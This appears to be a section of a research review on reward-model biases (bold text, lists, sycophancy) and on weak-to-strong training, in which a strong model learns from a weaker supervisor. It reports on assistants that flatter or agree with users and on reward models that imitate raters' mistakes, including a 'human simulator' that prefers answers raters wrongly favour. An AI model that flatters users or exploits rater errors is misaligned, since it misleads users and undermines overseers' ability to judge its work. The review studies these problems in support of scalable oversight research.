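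Removing formatted answers didn't fully work either. The reward model trained without them still scored the bold answer higher in 57.5% of the test pairs, although with 200 pairs this is only just distinguishable from 50%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with both kinds of biased pair. Leaving out all the format-biased examples only partly removed the bias and substantially lowered performance on RewardBench.

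Pretraining probably explains some of what remains, but indirectly. The layer that outputs the score is new, so the model doesn't reward bold text before reward training starts. But its internal representation of bold text may already be close to that of things raters reward, such as a well-organized answer. Training on plain answers can then also raise the scores of bold ones.

### Do raters teach reward models to flatter?

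Sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with or flatter their users, is usually explained as a rater preference that reward models learn. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports the claim that raters prefer it. The paper described pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. All else equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. The statistical model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

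Later evidence fits this account less well. The sycophancy features contributed little to Verhoeven and colleagues' results, and one even had the opposite effect. When only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing of a question without challenge, the reward models were worse at predicting the choice on held-out pairs, so they hadn't learned that such answers tend to win. If raters chose these answers by mistake, early stopping might help.

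The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers about half the time, roughly as often as people did. Language models acting as judges chose them 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge to correct human labels could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the raters didn't have.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined the labels in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. For example, a rater is right to prefer an answer that agrees with a user who says antibiotics don't work against viruses.

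Some of the sycophancy may also come from the example answers that developers usually train a language model on before they use preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used language models' internal representations to measure how strongly both kinds of data express sycophancy, and found that the preference data were not consistently more sycophantic. This compares only the data, so it doesn't show how much each stage of training changed the models' behaviour.

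### When is a habit an error?

True preferences depend on what people would choose after careful reading and fact-checking, so no feature of a response is always good or always bad. Agreeing with a user is an error when the user's claim is false. A longer answer may contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, or it may repeat itself. A model should usually comply with a request, but not when the user asks for tips on hiding evidence.

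Rewritten pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* help to separate real preferences from errors. People still mostly preferred lists when little else had changed, which suggests that they like lists. They didn't share the models' preference for added jargon, which suggests that the models were wrong. But people may reject a rewrite because it is clumsy, not because they dislike the feature being tested, and a vote among three people can't replace checking facts.

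Another test would be to show raters some of their own choices again with information they had missed, such as a note that a link is dead or a summary of what each answer contains. If most of them switch, the first choice was an error. If they stay with the long answer after learning that the short one contains the same information, they probably prefer it. The test would need a control group that sees the pairs again without new information, because people often change their minds anyway.

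Memorization scores might help identify one kind of pair on which the choice is a matter of taste. In PRISM, reward models predicted some pairs only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on them. These pairs often concerned controversial political topics, on which several answers could be acceptable. Verhoeven and colleagues present this pattern as tentative.

Once a developer knows that a habit is an error, they can weaken it by adding labels that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores changed little. But if people really do prefer lists, training on pairs in which the list always loses would teach the model the wrong preference.

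Each bias also seems to need its own correction. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers trained it to remove several biases other than formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

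## Can early stopping keep a strong model from copying a weaker supervisor's errors?

Early stopping can keep a strong model from copying some of a weaker supervisor's errors. But in the main experiment on reward models, even a perfectly timed stop recovered only a little more of the missing accuracy than training without early stopping. Stopping early helps most when the right answers are easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor's labels are a poor guide to when to stop.

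### What weak-to-strong training measures

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable model (the student) on labels from a less capable one (the supervisor). The supervisor's mistakes follow patterns. For example, it might misjudge most pairs in which the better answer depends on a calculation, and the student could learn that pattern from the many pairs that show it. Researchers also have better labels than the supervisor's, so they can check whether the student learned the right answers or the mistakes, which they can seldom do with data from human raters.

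Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup at OpenAI to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on the result. They also trained a copy of the large model on true labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

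PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it lost nothing by learning from weak labels.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network that classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels. It was therefore 4.1 points more accurate than AlexNet, which is 58% of the 7.1-point improvement it achieved with true labels. A stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels. Its improvement over AlexNet was larger, at 7.6 points, but this was only 42% of the 18.3-point improvement it achieved with true labels.

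### The ChatGPT reward models

Burns and colleagues tested language models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

Students recovered the least of the gap in reward modeling, usually only about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. On the language datasets, students recovered more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

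The reward-model task used human raters' choices as the true labels, so the experiment shows how well a student avoids a small model's mistakes in predicting those choices. It doesn't show how well the student avoids the raters' own mistakes.

Each reward model trained for one epoch. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout.

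Burns and colleagues then used the true test labels to find the best point to stop training each student. Stopping there typically added about 5 percentage points of PGR on the reward-model task, so a student that would otherwise recover 10% of the gap would recover about 15%. With a supervisor at 65% accuracy and a ceiling at 75%, those 5 points are worth only half a percentage point of accuracy. Even this may slightly overstate the benefit, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

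On the language datasets, the same procedure raised PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Stopping by weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the possible gain.

### Fitting the supervisor without memorizing pairs

The decline in accuracy can't come mainly from memorizing individual pairs, because each reward model was trained on every comparison only once and tested on new ones. The supervisor's label depends on the text of the two answers, so the student can learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, on new pairs. More data makes this easier. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would match its supervisor everywhere and have a PGR of 0.

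Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 new pairs. These invented figures show a student before and after it has learned more of the supervisor's mistakes:

| | Agrees with the 70 correct labels | Agrees with the 30 wrong labels | True accuracy | Agreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 66 | 18 | 78% | 84% |
| Later checkpoint | 69 | 27 | 72% | 96% |

A developer with only the supervisor's labels would choose the later checkpoint. The earlier argument for validating on noisy labels doesn't apply here, because it holds only when errors don't depend on the pair's content.

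The developer could use true labels to find the better checkpoint, but weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody can reliably supply them. Burns and colleagues call their stopping rule cheating and use it only to show how much accuracy the students lose by imitating their supervisors.

### Do stronger students copy less?

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, despite having more capacity to fit them. The same trend appeared in the reward models, which trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

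This is encouraging, since one might expect a larger model to imitate its supervisor more exactly. But larger reward models still didn't recover much of the gap. A larger student could also do better with true labels, so it can copy fewer mistakes and still fall far short of that performance.

A change to the loss reduced copying further. The confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current choice:

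target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's choice, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a 30% chance of being better and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. If the student's rounded choice has weight α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training slightly strengthens the student's preference instead of pulling it down towards 0.3. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns from the supervisor before its own choices count.

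The confidence loss is similar to ELR but uses only the student's latest prediction. Like ELR, it can reinforce the student's early mistakes.

On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. As intended, it reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. It also left less to gain from early stopping. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 points in ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

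Burns and colleagues had the most success with the ChatGPT reward models when they first trained the student to predict the text of the prompts and answers in the comparison data, ignoring which answers had won. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. When they also used true labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30 to 40%. The extra training may have made it easier for the student to find the differences that matter to raters, which would help it learn the true preference before the supervisor's mistakes. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may also have helped the student.

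In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from three familiar ways of handling noise: a noise-resistant loss, weight averaging during training and low-rank fine-tuning. They didn't tune these methods fully, so the results are weak evidence against each one, but the results fit the general pattern that methods designed for random errors help less with structured ones.

### Newer reward-model experiments

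Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the reward-model experiment with public models and data in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Supervisors with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters labeled pairs for students with 8 billion. The study covered twelve settings, pairing each of six datasets with two model families. The student beat its supervisor on new pairs from the same dataset in nine settings, and the average gain across all twelve was 1.2 percentage points.

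PGR is a poor summary of these results because some of the gaps between the supervisor and a student trained on the original labels were tiny. In one setting, the gap was less than a tenth of a point, so a gain of 0.82 points gives a PGR of about 1,000%. A PGR above 100% means that the student did better with weak labels than with the original ones, and differences this small can easily arise by chance.

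In this experiment, the confidence loss beat ordinary weak-to-strong training on the same dataset in half of the settings. Its large gains on the language datasets came when the student had far more pretraining compute than the supervisor, so the smaller compute gap here may explain why it had no consistent advantage.

Early stopping did help in the one setting where Le and colleagues tested it, with Llama models and a dataset called HelpSteer3. These are the student's gains over its supervisor, in percentage points of accuracy:

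| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

On HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 32% to about 47%. The stopping rule used a HelpSteer3 validation set. If that set kept its original labels, the rule relied on information that a developer with only a weak supervisor would not have.

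ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method, penalizes the student when its internal representation of an answer moves away from that of the original pretrained model. Unlike ELR, it relies on what the model learned before training on any labels. This can help if the pretrained features already distinguish good answers from bad ones, but the method isn't reliable. A Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

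Early stopping improved accuracy more on the other two datasets than on HelpSteer3 itself, so late in training the student must have been learning things that held only for HelpSteer3. These could be the supervisor's mistakes or peculiarities of the dataset. The peculiarities probably matter more. Across the whole study, ordinary students trailed the strongly supervised ceiling by an average of 6.37 points on unfamiliar datasets, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels.

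### Which errors does a student copy?

Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of error at the same error rate. In the simplest experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly. The student copied many of the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

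When they replaced these errors with the same number of random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student was then about as accurate as the original labels, because it had removed the random errors but kept the structured ones.

They then fine-tuned whole language models on labels with several kinds of error. One set of labels came from a real supervisor. For the others, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, on the examples the strong model found hardest, or on those it would have got right most confidently. PGR varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate.

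The order of learning also varied with the type of error. Students trained by a real supervisor often improved first and copied its mistakes later. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students fitted the errors much faster, as expected from the quality-and-length example. The time available for early stopping therefore depends on how simple the errors are, so it can't be predicted from the error rate alone.

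In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's judgement trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question stating what the supervisor thought the answer was. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. When a student can find the supervisor's answer in the question, training does little to make it learn anything else, and rewarding its confidence rarely changes that.

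### When is early stopping needed in theory?

A linear example shows what early stopping can and can't do. Suppose a student starts from zero and learns a supervisor's numerical scores by gradient descent. The true score has size 1 along one feature, and the supervisor's error adds 0.5 along a second, unrelated feature. After time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the supervisor's score along each feature, where λ is the speed at which it learns that feature. Let one feature have λ = 1 and the other λ = 0.1.

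| Training time | Student's squared error if the mistake is learned slowly | Student's squared error if the mistake is learned quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The supervisor's squared error is 0.25. If the student learns the supervisor's mistake slowly, stopping at time 3 removes more than 90% of that error. If it learns the mistake quickly, no stopping time gives it a lower error than the supervisor's.

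*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues) studies networks that train only their last layer, on top of fixed random features, and finds that early stopping allows the student to outperform its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) points out that stopping is essential in this setting because the analysis gives the student the supervisor's labels for the whole population of examples. With no sampling noise to obscure the supervisor's mistakes, a student trained for long enough reproduces them.

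Oh and colleagues study a limited number of examples instead. Each example contains an easy signal, a hard one or both, along with random noise. The supervisor can use only easy signals, so it does no better than guessing when an example has only a hard one. The student can learn both.

A small supervisor labeling preference data might notice that an answer is off topic but not that it gives a wrong drug dose. When one answer has both faults, the supervisor still picks the better answer. A student that can notice the dose can learn from such pairs to prefer answers without wrong doses, and then correctly rank pairs that differ only in the dose.

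Whether this requires early stopping depends on the amount of data. In a simulation with a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, Oh and colleagues found three outcomes:

| Weak labels | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | It fitted every label and did about as well as the supervisor |
| 2,000 | It fitted the labels and still beat the supervisor |
| 20,000 | It became almost perfectly accurate early on, then got worse |

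When data is abundant, they prove that a student stopped at a suitable time predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong. They observed the later decline in experiments but didn't prove it. They suggest that wrong labels dominate late in training, as random flips do, and can then make the student unlearn the hard signals.

In this theory, the supervisor guesses on examples it can't handle rather than consistently preferring the wrong answer. A supervisor with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the larger dose, would be harder to learn from.

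Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can sometimes outperform its weak supervisor without early stopping. Their student fits every weak label and has all the features needed to copy the supervisor exactly. The supervisor is barely better than guessing, yet with enough weak labels the student's accuracy approaches 100%.

This happens because the student has more features than examples, and the feature that determines the true label stands out more for the student than for the supervisor. The supervisor's errors are spread over many other features, which have little combined effect on new examples. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once the examples far outnumber the features.

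Medvedev and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their models, a student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does, so a supervisor slightly better than chance can't produce an accurate student. The two results rest on different assumptions, including how many labels the student is trained on, so neither refutes the other. Many of the ChatGPT reward models got worse within a single epoch, which suggests that having far more parameters than training pairs isn't enough to make a student accurate despite a weak supervisor.

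### Can a developer tell which errors the student will inherit?

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that how good the student will be depends on the part of the supervisor's error that remains after the student's learning rule has filtered it, not on the supervisor's overall accuracy. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases. The student's squared error is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error. Using the supervisors directly would have been better in the second case.

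Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled examples aren't always enough to determine which case applies. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor labels and trained student, but different true answers. The student does better than its supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, so no procedure that ignores the true answers can tell the two situations apart.

A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. That number depends on how many relevant differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Choosing between saved checkpoints of a reward model is a similar problem, and a developer could concentrate expert labels on pairs that the checkpoints rank differently. But the proofs cover only linear learners with squared error, so they don't establish how many labels a fine-tuned reward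 model would need.

True labels may also be useful after a student has copied some of its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal representation for a group of language datasets. The classifier's average accuracy was 72% without fine-tuning the student and 78% after fine-tuning it on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels thus made the correct answer easier to read from the student's representation, even though the student's own outputs were less accurate.

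### How much does a small model resemble a human rater?

A reward model could learn to predict which answer the rater will choose, without learning which answer is better. Alignment researchers call such a model a human simulator. Most of the labels fit both tasks, because the two have the same solution wherever raters are right. They differ where raters are wrong, such as on pairs with dead links, and there a model that predicts raters accurately will prefer the worse answer.

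Experiments with small supervisors may make this problem look easier than it is. A language model has probably learned a good deal about what people find convincing from pretraining on vast amounts of human writing, but it has had no comparable training in predicting a particular small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that human errors may be easier for larger models to imitate, even though the larger models in their experiments copied fewer of the small models' errors.

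Pretraining may make the experiments too optimistic in a second way. The student was probably trained on many correct answers to questions like those in the tests, so weak labels only need to bring out knowledge it already has. Pretraining text may contain few good answers to tasks that no person can do well.

In most of these experiments, the supervisor is trained on the same kind of data that it later labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that people may have to judge difficult and unfamiliar material, which would make their labels less reliable than the usual setup assumes.

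Human raters may be easier to learn from than a small model in one respect. A small model always judges a given pair the same way, so all its errors are in principle predictable. People are less consistent, as the repeated judgements described earlier showed, so part of their error is closer to random flips, which students can remove. The experiment that combined a supervisor's errors with random ones suggests that the mistakes raters make consistently would remain.

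Researchers could test the comparison directly by replacing the small model with people who know less than the experts providing the true labels. Burns and colleagues suggest an extreme version: having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.
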